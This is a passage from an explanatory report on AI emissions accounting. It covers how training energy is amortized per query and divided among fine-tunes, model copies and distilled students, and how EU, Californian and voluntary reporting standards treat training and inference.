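Deciding what the training line should contain is harder. A developer can report the undivided total, such as Meta's 2,040 tonnes, without forecasting use or correcting the figure later, but a customer can't use it without knowing the model's lifetime volume. Customers can apply a figure per token directly, but it can't be checked. The framework would accept the figure per token alone, because developers regard their volumes as commercially sensitive. Publishing both figures reveals the forecast, since 6,000 MWh in total and 0.5 Wh per query imply 12 billion queries. Scope3 suggests publishing the percentage of training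 not yet assigned, to avoid disclosing actual use. But if the total and the rate are public, readers can still calculate actual use from that percentage. A fall from 100% to 83% in the first year would mean that about 1,000 MWh had been assigned, which corresponds to about 2 billion queries.

The framework also ranks training below operating energy in its list of data that providers should disclose, partly on the grounds that training is a modest part of the footprint of widely used models. That is probably right for the most popular models, but outsiders can't confirm it for any particular model without the training total and the lifetime volume. A developer that won't publish its volume could at least state that it exceeds some multiple of break-even. If it were more than nine times break-even, for example, customers would know that training is below 10% of the total.

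For the hypothetical model, a useful disclosure would give 0.3 Wh per query for operation, 0.5 Wh for training (6,000 MWh over a forecast 12 billion queries) and 0.8 Wh for the total. If the model then retired after 8 billion queries, the developer would correct the training figure to 0.75 Wh and the total to 1.05 Wh, leaving the operation figure unchanged.

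## Dividing training among fine-tunes, copies and distilled models

The calculations so far assume that the developer who trains a model also serves all its users, but many organisations may rely on the same training. A company can fine-tune an openly released base model, training it a little further on its own data. A developer can also train a smaller model on a large model's output. Anyone who wants to spread the emissions from the original training over queries must first divide them among these organisations.

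### The ISO order of preference

ISO 14044 ranks the ways of handling a process that serves several products. An analyst should first try to avoid allocation, either by subdividing the process into parts that each serve one product or expanding the system to include the functions of all the products. If neither works, the analyst should divide the impacts by physical relationships, meaning how inputs and emissions change with the amount of each product. The last resort is some other relationship, such as the products' economic value. An amendment to the standard, ISO's *Environmental management* (2020), states that allocation methods "reflect value choices, intentionally or unintentionally".

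Subdivision can assign the energy of each firm's fine-tuning run to that firm's model, because the run serves no other model, but it can't divide the energy of the base model's training, which serves every firm at once. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, subdivision would assign that version the 98 MWh of its own post-training and leave about 1,515 MWh of shared stages to divide.

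System expansion can mean reporting the base model and all its fine-tunes as one system with one total. That total is correct, but it doesn't give any firm a figure for its own product. System expansion can also mean subtracting from the total the emissions of whatever the other products replace. In ISO's example, a plant burns fuel to produce heat and electricity. The analyst subtracts the emissions of generating the same electricity elsewhere and assigns the remainder to the heat.

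System expansion only requires each fine-tuned model to replace some product outside the system. The fine-tuned models don't have to be substitutes for each other, though Bashir and colleagues reject the method for base models because they aren't. The method is hard to apply because nobody can say which product each one replaces. It could be a model trained from scratch, or a fine-tune of a rival base model whose training is also over. If 999 of 1,000 fine-tunes each replaced a new 10,000-tonne training run, the analyst would subtract almost 10 million tonnes and leave the last firm with a large negative footprint. If they replaced fine-tunes of a rival model, the analyst would subtract almost nothing.

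ISO allows physical allocation only if the producer can vary the amounts of the products independently and doing so changes the inputs or emissions. A chemical plant that makes three products from ammonia and ethylene oxide meets this condition, because each extra kilogram of one product needs a known amount of each ingredient. Training a base model doesn't meet it, because the energy that went into the model stays the same if one firm abandons its fine-tune or doubles its traffic. Bashir and colleagues reject physical allocation for a different reason, that nobody can observe each firm's share of the use of an open model. Better measurement would remove their objection, but training would still fail ISO's condition. Dividing training energy by tokens is therefore a convention, even though tokens look like a physical quantity.

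That leaves economic value or some other relationship. The standard allows almost any that an analyst can justify, so the choice has to depend on each rule's practical effects.

### A thousand fine-tunes of one model

Suppose that training a base model emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2e and that 1,000 firms each emit 5 tonnes fine-tuning it, for a total of 15,000 tonnes. The trainer offers no service of its own. One of the firms runs a free chatbot with 30% of all the tokens and 5% of all the revenue. Another sells a medical service with 0.5% of the tokens and 20% of the revenue. A university laboratory has 0.001% of the tokens and no revenue. Their product footprints would include these amounts of training, in tonnes:

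| Rule for the base model | Chatbot | Medical service | Laboratory | Trainer | Sum of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user claims the whole | 10,005 | 10,005 | 10,005 | 0 | 10,005,000 |
| Only the trainer reports it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Shares by tokens | 3,005 | 55 | 5.1 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Shares by revenue | 505 | 2,005 | 5 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Shares by download, one each | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15,000 |
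| No one reports it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5,000 |

If every user reports all of the base model's training emissions, the reports add up to 667 times the actual emissions. Published figures make this kind of double counting easy. Meta has disclosed 65 tonnes for its Code Llama series, which *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) lists as covering three sizes in three variants. Anyone who assigned the 65 tonnes to each of the nine models would reach 585 tonnes. The rule also gives firms no credit for reuse. A firm that fine-tunes the existing base model reports 10,005 tonnes, the same as if it had first trained an identical base model itself.

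If no one reports the base model, two thirds of the emissions are not counted. The rule requires no data, and it rewards developers for labelling as much of their training as possible "base" and only the last step as their product.

Having only the trainer report avoids both errors and needs only the trainer's own records. But it hides the base model's emissions from the firms that choose between base models. They would see 5 tonnes per fine-tune whether the base model took 10,000 tonnes to train or 1,000. The trainer in the example also has no service to spread the 10,000 tonnes over, so those emissions would appear in its annual inventory but not in the footprint of any query. If it did run a service and answered a tenth of all queries, each of those queries would be assigned ten times the average training emissions per query.

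Dividing training by tokens reflects how much each firm uses the model, but someone has to know every firm's token count. Each firm's share also depends on the others' use. If the chatbot doubled its traffic, the medical service's share of the base model would fall from 50 to 38 tonnes, even if its own use stayed the same. The trainer can prevent this by publishing a fixed rate in advance. With a forecast of 100 trillion tokens, the rate would be 0.1 kg per million tokens, the default in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. The reports then add up to the base model's total only if the forecast is right, and firms can reduce their share by under-reporting their tokens.

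Dividing training in proportion to revenue requires data that firms rarely disclose, and a bank that puts the model in its app can't easily tell how much of its revenue came from the model. Bashir and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because a model's apparent carbon efficiency would depend on how profitably a firm sells it. The earlier argument that customers' payments fund future training doesn't apply here, because users of a free base model pay the trainer nothing.

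Download counts are public, but they are a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) gives 476.0 million downloads for Meta's Llama models by March 2026. Dividing 10,000 tonnes of training emissions by that number gives 21 grams per download. A firm that downloads the model once and answers a billion queries would be assigned 21 grams, while a programmer whose automated test downloads it every night would be assigned 7.7 kg in a year. The programmer could reduce this share by keeping a local copy, but that would not change the energy used for training.

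Bashir and colleagues list three candidate conventions: reporting by the trainer alone, a published rate per download or per call, and a fraction that each user declares and explains. No one has adopted any of them as a standard. Declared fractions are the least reliable, because nothing requires them to add up to 100%. If each of the 1,000 firms declared 0.05%, half of the base model's emissions would go unreported, and if each declared 1%, the firms would together report ten times the actual emissions.

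They also suggest looking at how companies account for joint ventures, where each partner reports either in proportion to its ownership or according to who controls the venture. But users of an open model have no recorded stakes like those of joint venture partners, which add up to 100%. Under the control approach, the trainer would report everything. Another suggestion is to pass footprints down the supply chain through a data network such as Catena-X, which the car industry uses. Each user would then receive the trainer's figure but would still need a rule for what share of it to claim.

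### Chains and mergers

A fine-tune can itself be fine-tuned. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, 7% of downloads are of models that have gone through at least two rounds of derivation, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). A rate per token works fairly well for such chains. The last firm in the chain adds the base model's rate to the rates of the fine-tunes in between and multiplies the sum by its own tokens.

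Developers also merge models, for example by averaging their parameters. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which maps the family trees of 1.86 million models, notes that a model has at most one parent unless it is a merge. Suppose two fine-tunes of the same base model each carry 10 tonnes for the base and 5 tonnes of their own. A merged model that inherits everything from both would carry 30 tonnes, counting the base model's 10 tonnes twice. To avoid this, its developer has to trace its ancestry and apply the base model's rate once.

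The invented example probably gives fine-tuning too much weight. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the 5,227 models on Hugging Face with more than 5,000 downloads emitted about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000. Fine-tuned models account for about 4,000 tonnes, or 7% of the total, compared with a third in the example. The rest comes from base and stand-alone models. Reports that covered only fine-tuning would therefore leave out a larger share of training emissions than the example suggests.

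(EU law has to decide when a fine-tuner becomes responsible for a model in its own right, and its one-third rule for this comes up in the section on legal thresholds.)

### Copies of one model

A popular model runs as many copies at once, each on its own chips but with the same parameters. Dividing the training energy by the number of copies gives a figure that falls whenever the operator adds copies, even though adding them saves no energy. Extra copies may waste energy, because chips that handle fewer requests at a time use more energy per request.

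Take the earlier hypothetical model, with 6,000 MWh of training and 12 billion queries. Suppose its operator runs either 1,000 copies or 2,000 half-empty ones, and that the half-empty copies need 0.4 Wh per query instead of 0.3 Wh:

| | 1,000 copies | 2,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training per copy | 6.0 MWh | 3.0 MWh |
| Operation per copy | 3.6 MWh | 2.4 MWh |
| Total per copy | 9.6 MWh | 5.4 MWh |
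| Total per query | 0.8 Wh | 0.9 Wh |
| Total for the service | 9,600 MWh | 10,800 MWh |

The service uses 12.5% more energy, and its footprint per query rises by the same percentage, but its footprint per copy falls by 44%. Units of work, such as queries, are therefore a better basis than copies for dividing training within a service. The number of copies does matter for embodied emissions, because each additional copy occupies chips whose manufacture caused emissions.

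The number of copies is also hard to define. Operators start and stop copies as traffic changes, and people store the same parameters in many places. Wang and colleagues found that many of the more than two million entries on Hugging Face are re-uploads, conversions to another file format or compressed versions, none of which involve new training. If a rule gave each entry an equal share of the training, a developer could shrink its model's share by uploading the same file under other names.

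Dividing by copies can still be a reasonable fallback if nobody can measure how much work the copies do. If a phone maker installs a small model on 100 million phones and collects no usage data, it could divide 100 tonnes of training emissions equally and assign 1 gram to each phone. Phones suit this method because they are products with their own footprints, and their number doesn't depend on how the maker organises its servers.

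### Distillation and the recycling rules

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher may generate the training text, or it may supply its probabilities for each possible next token, which the student is trained to match. In both cases the developer has to run the teacher, which uses energy beyond that used to train the student.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* compares this to open-loop recycling, in which material from one product goes into a different one. NCASI (2019), a research organisation for the forest-products industry, gives the example of office paper that becomes tissue paper. Someone has to decide how much of the impact of making the original fibre belongs to the tissue. Life-cycle analysts have three main rules for this:

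- Under the *cut-off rule*, the recycled product carries only the collection and reprocessing. The original production stays with the first product.
- Under the *avoided-burden rule*, the first product receives a credit for the new material that recycling replaces. ISO requires the next product to carry that credit as a burden, so that the total still adds up.
- Under a *shared-burden rule*, each product carries part of the original production, often half.

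The GHG Protocol's product standard allows either a recycled-content method, which works like the cut-off rule, or a closed-loop approximation, which credits recycling for the new material it displaces. A company must report the displaced emissions separately.

Suppose training the teacher emitted 10,000 tonnes, generating the student's training data emitted 50 and training the student emitted 200. Without the teacher's output, an equally good student would have taken 1,200 tonnes to train. Distillation therefore avoided 950 tonnes, which is the teacher's credit under the avoided-burden rule:

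| Rule | Teacher (tonnes) | Student (tonnes) | Sum (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 10,000 | 50 + 200 = 250 | 10,250 |
| Avoided burden | 10,000 − 950 = 9,050 | 250 + 950 = 1,200 | 10,250 |
| Shared burden, half each | 5,000 | 250 + 5,000 = 5,250 | 10,250 |

The student's footprint varies by a factor of 21 depending on the rule. The student gets the whole benefit of distillation under the cut-off rule, but the teacher gets it under the avoided-burden rule, which leaves the student with a footprint no lower than that of a model trained without a teacher. The 1,200 tonnes is also the least certain number in the example, because it is an estimate for a model that nobody trained.

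The comparison with paper fails when there are several students, because a sheet of office paper can become tissue only once, while a teacher can train any number of students and continue to serve its own users. If ten students each carried half of the teacher's training, the reports would include 55,000 tonnes for training that emitted 10,000. To avoid this, the students would have to split one half among them, at 500 tonnes each, and the developer would need to know their number in advance or keep correcting the figures. The avoided-burden rule still gives the correct total with many students, but 20 of them would give the teacher credits of 19,000 tonnes and a footprint of minus 9,000, so using the teacher would appear to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

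Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, express the choice as a fraction λ:

$$\text{student's production footprint} = \text{own training} + \text{running the teacher} + \lambda \times \text{teacher's training}$$

The cut-off rule sets λ to 0, and an equal division between teacher and student sets it to 0.5. If a developer builds the teacher only to produce one student, λ is 1, and with K such students it is 1/K for each. The study used 1 in its main experiments, on translation models trained for the study. It used 0 for students of the language model Qwen3, because nobody outside Qwen3's developer knows how much its training emitted. In practice, the choice of rule may depend on what data are available.

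The choice of λ doesn't affect whether to distil a teacher that already exists, because its training has already happened. The student only has to save enough in operation to make up for the distillation. In English-to-Icelandic translation, Attieh and colleagues found that some students had lower total emissions than the teacher after a million tokens when the models translated one sentence at a time. When the models handled requests in batches, the students needed about 285 million to 3.75 billion tokens to reach that point, because batching made the teacher more efficient too.

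### The cost of running the teacher

Developers often report only the student's own training, which covers less than the cut-off rule does. Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured how much this leaves out. They used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 teacher and students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and also fine-tuned the same students on the original data without a teacher. They ran everything on one chip and did not count the teacher's own training.

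For the smallest student, the results in kilowatt-hours were:

| Stage | Without a teacher | Teacher writes the data | Teacher supplies probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the teacher | 0 | 10.60 | 11.00 |
| Training the student | 6.30 | 5.35 | 5.20 |
| Preparing data and testing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total | 7.00 | 16.65 | 16.90 |

Training the student by distillation on the teacher's text takes 15% less energy than training it without a teacher, but including the teacher's work raises the total to 2.4 times the energy of training without one. The student's quality score hardly changed (0.71, against 0.69 without a teacher), and the larger students scored clearly worse with distillation than without it.

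Running the teacher model can cause far more emissions than training the student. When Attieh and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write Spanish translations for training a 0.6-billion-parameter student, generating the data caused about 1,048 grams of CO2e and training the student caused 19. Reporting only the student's training would have left out 98% of these emissions.

A developer can use the teacher's output again for other students, which spreads the energy of producing it. Lambert and Luccioni calculate the number of students at which distillation breaks even:

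$$N^* = \frac{\text{energy to run the teacher}}{\text{student's training without a teacher} - \text{student's training with one}}$$

For the smallest student and text written by the teacher, the threshold is 10.60 ÷ (6.30 − 5.35), or about 11 students. For the 7-billion-parameter student, it is about 6. These thresholds apply to one chip and one family of models, and they account only for energy, not for the lower quality of the larger distilled students.

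Even the cut-off rule needs an allocation step when data is reused. If 11 student models share one dataset, each should be assigned about 1 of the 10.60 kWh, but a developer who publishes the dataset can't know how many people will train on it. Lambert and Luccioni recommend publishing such data with the energy used to produce it, and reporting both the student's own energy and the full total with the assumed number of reuses.

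A company that keeps its teacher's parameters private can also raise the energy needed for distillation. Outsiders usually can't see the teacher's probabilities, so they have to generate complete texts with it. Attieh and colleagues argue that this may force them into methods with higher emissions, and that the teacher's owner is then partly responsible. Their results only partly support this argument. Matching probabilities usually gave the better trade-off for their medium-sized translation students, but it caused slightly more emissions than generating text in the Qwen3 tests.

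### Teachers that exist only to be distilled

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends the cut-off rule. The student's developer would count the computation the teacher performs for the student, and all of the teacher's training would stay with the teacher. The framework compares this to recycled aluminium, which carries the energy of remelting but none of the original smelter's emissions. The rule avoids double counting and requires only data that the developer can measure. The framework also presents the rule's incentive for distillation as an advantage, since a student needs less training of its own.

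It admits a near-term bias that will tend to make student models look better than they should. Their lower training figures reflect the savings from distillation, while the failed runs and experiments behind leading models mostly go unreported.

A more serious objection concerns teachers that a developer builds mainly to distil. In the earlier example, if the developer never offers the teacher to users, there are no teacher queries to spread its 10,000 tonnes over, and the student's footprint includes only 250 of the 10,250 tonnes, or 2.4%. The comparison with aluminium doesn't cover this case, because recycled metal comes from a can or a window frame that somebody used, and the emissions from the original smelting belong to that product. A company that smelted ingots only to remelt them into cans couldn't call the cans recycled and leave out the smelting emissions. A teacher used only to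 train one student is likewise an intermediate step in making that student, so all of its training belongs in the student's footprint.

Many teachers do some of both. A sensible rule is to treat the student's developer as one more customer, so that λ in the formula is the share of the teacher's lifetime output that goes into training the student. Suppose the teacher generates 100 billion tokens for the student. If it produces 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime, the student is assigned 0.1% of the teacher's training, or 10 tonnes, and its footprint is 260 tonnes. If the teacher produces only another 300 billion tokens for ordinary users, the student is assigned a quarter of the training, and its footprint is 2,750 tonnes. If the teacher has no other users, the student is assigned all of the training.

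This rule would also remove an inconsistency in the framework, under which an ordinary customer who buys 100 billion tokens from the teacher would report 10 tonnes of amortized training at the default rate, while a developer who buys the same tokens to train a student would report none. But the developer would have to forecast the teacher's lifetime output, which the cut-off rule makes unnecessary. For a teacher with heavy public use, the difference in reported training is small enough to ignore.

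### Models whose use nobody can observe

Bashir and colleagues suggest estimating how much an openly released model is used from download counts, samples of calls to hosted versions, or surveys. They expect these methods to give only the order of magnitude.

The public signals also change quickly. *The ATOM Report* tracks which base models developers choose for new fine-tunes and other adaptations. The share of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. If Meta had made a forecast at the peak by assuming its share would stay constant, that forecast would have been about four times too high by early 2026, unless the total number of adaptations had grown enough to make up for the lost share.

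The training total is often missing too. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face have any disclosed environmental footprint. Outsiders can still estimate the total with the researchers' method, which uses computation, hardware and location. After the researchers removed outliers and unreliable disclosures, about 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure. Lifetime use is much less certain. In the earlier customer example, the range of forecasts changed the training rate per token by a factor of 100.

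No allocation rule can make the shares add up to the trainer's total when users are unknown, but the trainer can report its full total once and publish a provisional rate per token. Each user would then report its inherited share on a separate line, marked as already included in the trainer's total. Corporate supply-chain reporting also lets the same tonnes appear in more than one company's inventory. In the example, the medical service would report 5 tonnes for its own fine-tuning and 50 tonnes inherited from the base model. Product comparisons would use all 55 tonnes, but a total across organisations would include only the 5, because the trainer already reports the base model's 10,000 tonnes.

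## Reporting under current rules and standards

None of the main reporting rules or standards requires developers to publish all three numbers needed to calculate a query's full footprint: total training energy, the number of queries served over the model's lifetime, and operating energy per query.

| Instrument | Who reports | What they report | Training and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models | Training energy, shown to authorities on request | Training as one total, inference only as FLOP for a test task |
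| EU data-centre rating scheme (proposed) | Operators of data centres of about 500 kW or more | Energy and water efficiency of each site | Combined |
| California's corporate emissions law | Large companies doing business in the state | Annual emissions from their own sources and purchased power | Combined |
| SCI for AI (voluntary) | Builders and users of AI systems | Emissions per unit of work | Separate scores |
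| AFNOR SPEC 2314 (voluntary) | Anyone assessing an AI system | Several environmental impacts | Separate phases |
| UN transparency initiative (voluntary) | AI companies | Carbon, water and land footprints | No set division |

### Energy under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to keep technical documentation that includes the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (Annex XI). Developers who don't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources they used.

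Developers provide this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Both must keep it confidential, so the public doesn't see it. Developers of openly licensed models don't have to prepare it unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category that depends partly on training compute. Léobet and colleagues place Lucie 7B outside that category, so its developers probably had no duty to document the energy use behind the footprint they published.

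The annex doesn't specify whether "energy consumption of the model" means training, inference or both. The preceding item, the computation used to train the model, suggests training, but the energy item itself doesn't mention training. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) summarizes the duty as covering both training and operations. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that for compute, the Act concerns only what a developer uses to develop a model. The training-only reading is easier to apply, because a developer can meter its own training but not the copies of an open model that other companies run.

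The Commission could settle the question by setting measurement methods in a delegated act, a detailed rule the law lets it adopt. Kilian Gross of the AI Office said the Commission could do this once it had a methodology (Euronews, 2024). In spring 2026 the Commission was still consulting companies on how to measure energy in both training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the Commission may also use the results for an energy and emissions label for AI.

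The 2026 amendment of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, seems to have left the energy duty unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online text of the article that creates the duty, includes changes up to 27 July 2026 but marks none in this article, which still refers to the energy item in Annex XI. The amendment mainly dealt with problems such as missing standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models and was directing developers to the Code of Practice instead.

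### What developers enter on the Code's form

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Model Documentation Form* resolves the ambiguity by specifying the energy used for training. Developers enter the amount in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and describe in about 100 words how they measured or estimated it. If a compute supplier withholds the necessary data, developers may enter "N/A" and state what is missing.

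The form doesn't specify whether to count experiments, failed runs or cooling. With a development multiplier like Olmo 3's, two developers could follow the instructions and enter figures that differ more than fivefold for the same model.

The AI Office can partly check which boundary a developer used, because it also receives the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the total training FLOP. If a dense model's reported FLOP are close to 6 per parameter per training token, the developer has probably counted little besides the final training run. The energy figure may use a different boundary, but the AI Office can divide the FLOP by the energy and compare the result with the FLOP per unit of energy that the hardware can plausibly achieve.

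For inference, developers enter only the FLOP for a test task they choose, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and the hardware they ran it on. Energy use is hard to estimate from these entries, because it varied by a factor of twenty for nearly the same FLOP in the OLMo 2 7B tests. The form also has no entry for how much people use the model, so even the AI Office couldn't use it to calculate training's share of the energy or compute per query.

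The industry submission asked the Code's drafters to delete the inference entry because it went beyond the Act and risked exposing trade secrets, but they kept it. The first objection has some support in the Act's wording. The second is weaker, since a test on a stated task reveals nothing about traffic. (Dividing the FLOP by twice the number of tokens does give roughly how many parameters the model uses per token, which some developers prefer to keep secret.)

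The form also lists the information developers should give to companies that build products on the model, but energy isn't included. These companies need a training figure for their own emissions reports and have to get it some other way.

### Rating the data centre

Operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment report energy and water indicators to a European database under a European Commission regulation. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a public rating for each site. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise the proposal, and that the first rating labels should appear in 2027.

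Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a July draft that grades sites from A to G on power usage effectiveness (PUE) and on litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Neither measure depends on what the computers are doing, so a site that only trains models and one that only answers queries would get the same grade if their cooling were equally good. If a model were trained in Texas and served from Ireland, the European data would cover only the serving.

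The rating could get worse when a site becomes more efficient. Suppose the computers in a data centre use 100 GWh a year and the cooling and other overhead use 10 GWh, for a PUE of 1.10. The operator installs servers that do the same work with 50 GWh, but the overhead falls only to 8 GWh because part of it is fixed. Total consumption drops by 47%, but PUE rises to 1.16 and the site loses its A rating, which requires 1.15 or less. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised an earlier draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment. Linklaters says that a review due by the end of 2028 may consider adding indicators for it.

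The European Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

### Company emissions in California

Corporate inventories divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, for example from gas turbines on its site. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the power it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain, including its suppliers and the use of its products.

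California's law applies to about 2,500 companies that do business in the state and pass a billion-dollar threshold. They had to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in November 2026. Hours before the deadline, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld that requirement but blocked the Scope 3 reports due in 2027. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change* (2026) notes that the state could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

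The law covers OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had published an emissions report before. But a Scope 1 and 2 total doesn't separate training from inference, or AI from other computing. Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that technology companies' existing reports generally don't list AI separately.

### Training in the supply chain

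The court's ruling matters for AI because the scope that training falls into depends on who runs the computers:

| | Data-centre operator | Developer | Developer's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs its own data centre | (same company) | Scope 2, or Scope 1 for power it generates on site | Scope 3 |
| Developer rents computing from a cloud company | Scope 2, or Scope 1 for power it generates on site | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |

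(A long lease of a whole building can fall on either side, depending on who controls the operation.)

Suppose two developers each use 6,000 MWh for training on a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2e per kWh. One owns its data centre and the other rents from a cloud company. If only Scopes 1 and 2 count, the owner reports 2,400 tonnes for the training and the renter reports none. The renter's 2,400 tonnes still appear in the cloud company's report, if the law covers that company, but readers can't separate them from the emissions of video streaming or web hosting. Neither developer reports the emissions from making the chips, because these fall in Scope 3 for any company that buys or rents chips.

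Customers' inventories can also be less complete or less accurate when developers don't disclose training emissions. The hypothetical model from earlier uses 0.3 Wh per query for operation, plus 0.5 Wh of amortized training energy. A customer that sends it 60 million queries in a year would report 7.2 tonnes for operation and 12 tonnes for training, all in Scope 3. Without a training figure from the developer, the customer could report only the 7.2 tonnes or use a generic estimate for training. A customer that doesn't have to report Scope 3 has less reason to ask the developer for that figure.

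Leaving out Scope 3 doesn't necessarily reduce the economy-wide total for emissions from electricity, since each tonne should already be in some operator's Scope 1 or 2. Scope 3 deliberately counts the same tonnes again to show which purchases they support. California's remaining reports could therefore help track the growth of data-centre emissions, but they are almost no use to buyers choosing between models.

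*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reviews the emissions data that some cloud companies voluntarily give their customers. Amazon's console, launched in April 2026, divides emissions by service and region but gives no figure per token. Microsoft's dashboard doesn't show its AI services separately, and Google's cloud tool leaves out training.

The GHG Protocol is revising its Scope 3 standard, and a working group has proposed specifications for the carbon intensity of software. The framework already counts AI and cloud services as purchased goods and services, and the specifications would make this formal. The protocol doesn't yet formally endorse market-based figures in Scope 3. The choice between market-based and location-based figures makes a large difference for training. Meta's model card for Llama 3.3, for example, gives location-based emissions in the thousands of tonnes and market-based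 emissions of zero, so a customer could report substantial training emissions or none.

### Voluntary standards

The Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) standard from the Green Software Foundation gives emissions as a rate:

$$\text{SCI} = \frac{E \times I + M}{R}$$

where E is the energy the software uses, I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, M is the embodied emissions and R is the functional unit. For hardware, M is the part of the manufacturing emissions that belongs to the job:

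$$M = \text{manufacturing emissions} \times \frac{\text{time reserved}}{\text{expected lifespan}} \times \frac{\text{resources reserved}}{\text{total resources}}$$

This is essentially the calculation that gave 0.013 kg per chip per hour for the OLMo servers.

When it extended the standard to AI, the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) proposed counting training among the embodied emissions. It also acknowledged that training would need its own method of division. The hardware equation can't be applied directly because "total resources" has no obvious meaning for a trained model. A server has a fixed number of chips, but a developer can make any number of copies of a model.

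SCI for AI, the version that the foundation later ratified, gives separate scores to those who build a model and those who use it. A user can calculate its score from the energy of running the model, without forecasting lifetime volume. This avoids the hardest part of amortization, but the user's score leaves out training, and nobody can add the two scores if their units differ. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* also points out that the standard specifies how customers should structure their accounts but not what providers must disclose.

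SPEC 2314, the 2024 framework for "frugal" AI from the French national standards body AFNOR, is broader. It divides the life of an AI system into seven phases (data, design, training, validation, deployment, use and end of life) and covers several kinds of environmental impact. Léobet and colleagues applied it to Lucie 7B and reported 76 cubic metres of water as well as the 21.1 tonnes of CO2e. They used two functional units, an hour on one chip and the whole pretraining run, neither of which divides the impact of training across later use. They stopped at the validation phase because they had no data on how people would use the model. The study has not had the full critical review described in the ISO standards.

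The seven phases make such omissions easy to see, because anyone comparing Lucie with another model can check which phases each study covers. A reader who wants a figure per query still has to supply the number of queries the model handles over its lifetime.

The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists 13 standards, tools and company reports. Eight of them cover both training and inference, four cover only inference, and one has no stated scope. Those that cover both may still report them separately. The French developer Mistral, for instance, gives one set of impacts for training its Large 2 model and another for a 400-token answer. The four that cover only inference include Google's report on its Gemini service and two tools that customers might use to compare models, EcoLogits and AI Energy Score.

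In June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints and to run all data centres on renewable power by 2030. UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) announced the plan, and participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026). A company could presumably satisfy the disclosure request with an annual total for its data centres. That would be a real advance for some developers, but readers still couldn't tell how much of the total came from training.

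### One model in three reports

The hypothetical model used 6,000 MWh for training and answers 2, 6 and 4 billion queries over three years. Suppose that 2,000 MWh of the training energy went into the final run, and that the model has 100 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and trained on 5 trillion tokens. The final run then took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Leaving out hardware manufacture, the developer would report:

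| | AI Act form | California report | SCI for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Authorities, on request | The public | Whoever the company shows it to |
| Training | 2,000 or 6,000 MWh, depending on the boundary | Part of 2,640 tonnes in year 1 | 267 g per 10^18 FLOP |
| Inference | 2 × 10^16 FLOP per 100,000 tokens | The rest of year 1, then 720 and 480 tonnes | 0.12 g per query |
| Lifetime volume | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

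Of the three, only the form shows the size of the training effort, though the public can't read it. If the developer runs its own data centre and has no other models, as assumed here, the California column shows the burst of emissions in the year of training. Anyone concerned with the climate or the grid would want to see that burst, but a reader couldn't tell that training caused it. If the developer rented its computing, the column would be empty.

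SCI for AI gives the clearest operating figure, but its score for the builder is less useful if the builder chooses FLOP as the unit, as the standard allows. The final run emitted 800 tonnes over 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The whole project emitted 2,400 tonnes over about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, if the experiments ran as efficiently as the final run. Both come to 267 g per 10^18 FLOP. A builder could triple its training compute without changing its score, because the score measures only emissions per FLOP.

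The full product footprint is 0.32 g per query, including 0.20 g of amortized training. A reader with all three reports still could not calculate this total, because none of them gives the lifetime number of queries.

### Category rules and commercial secrecy

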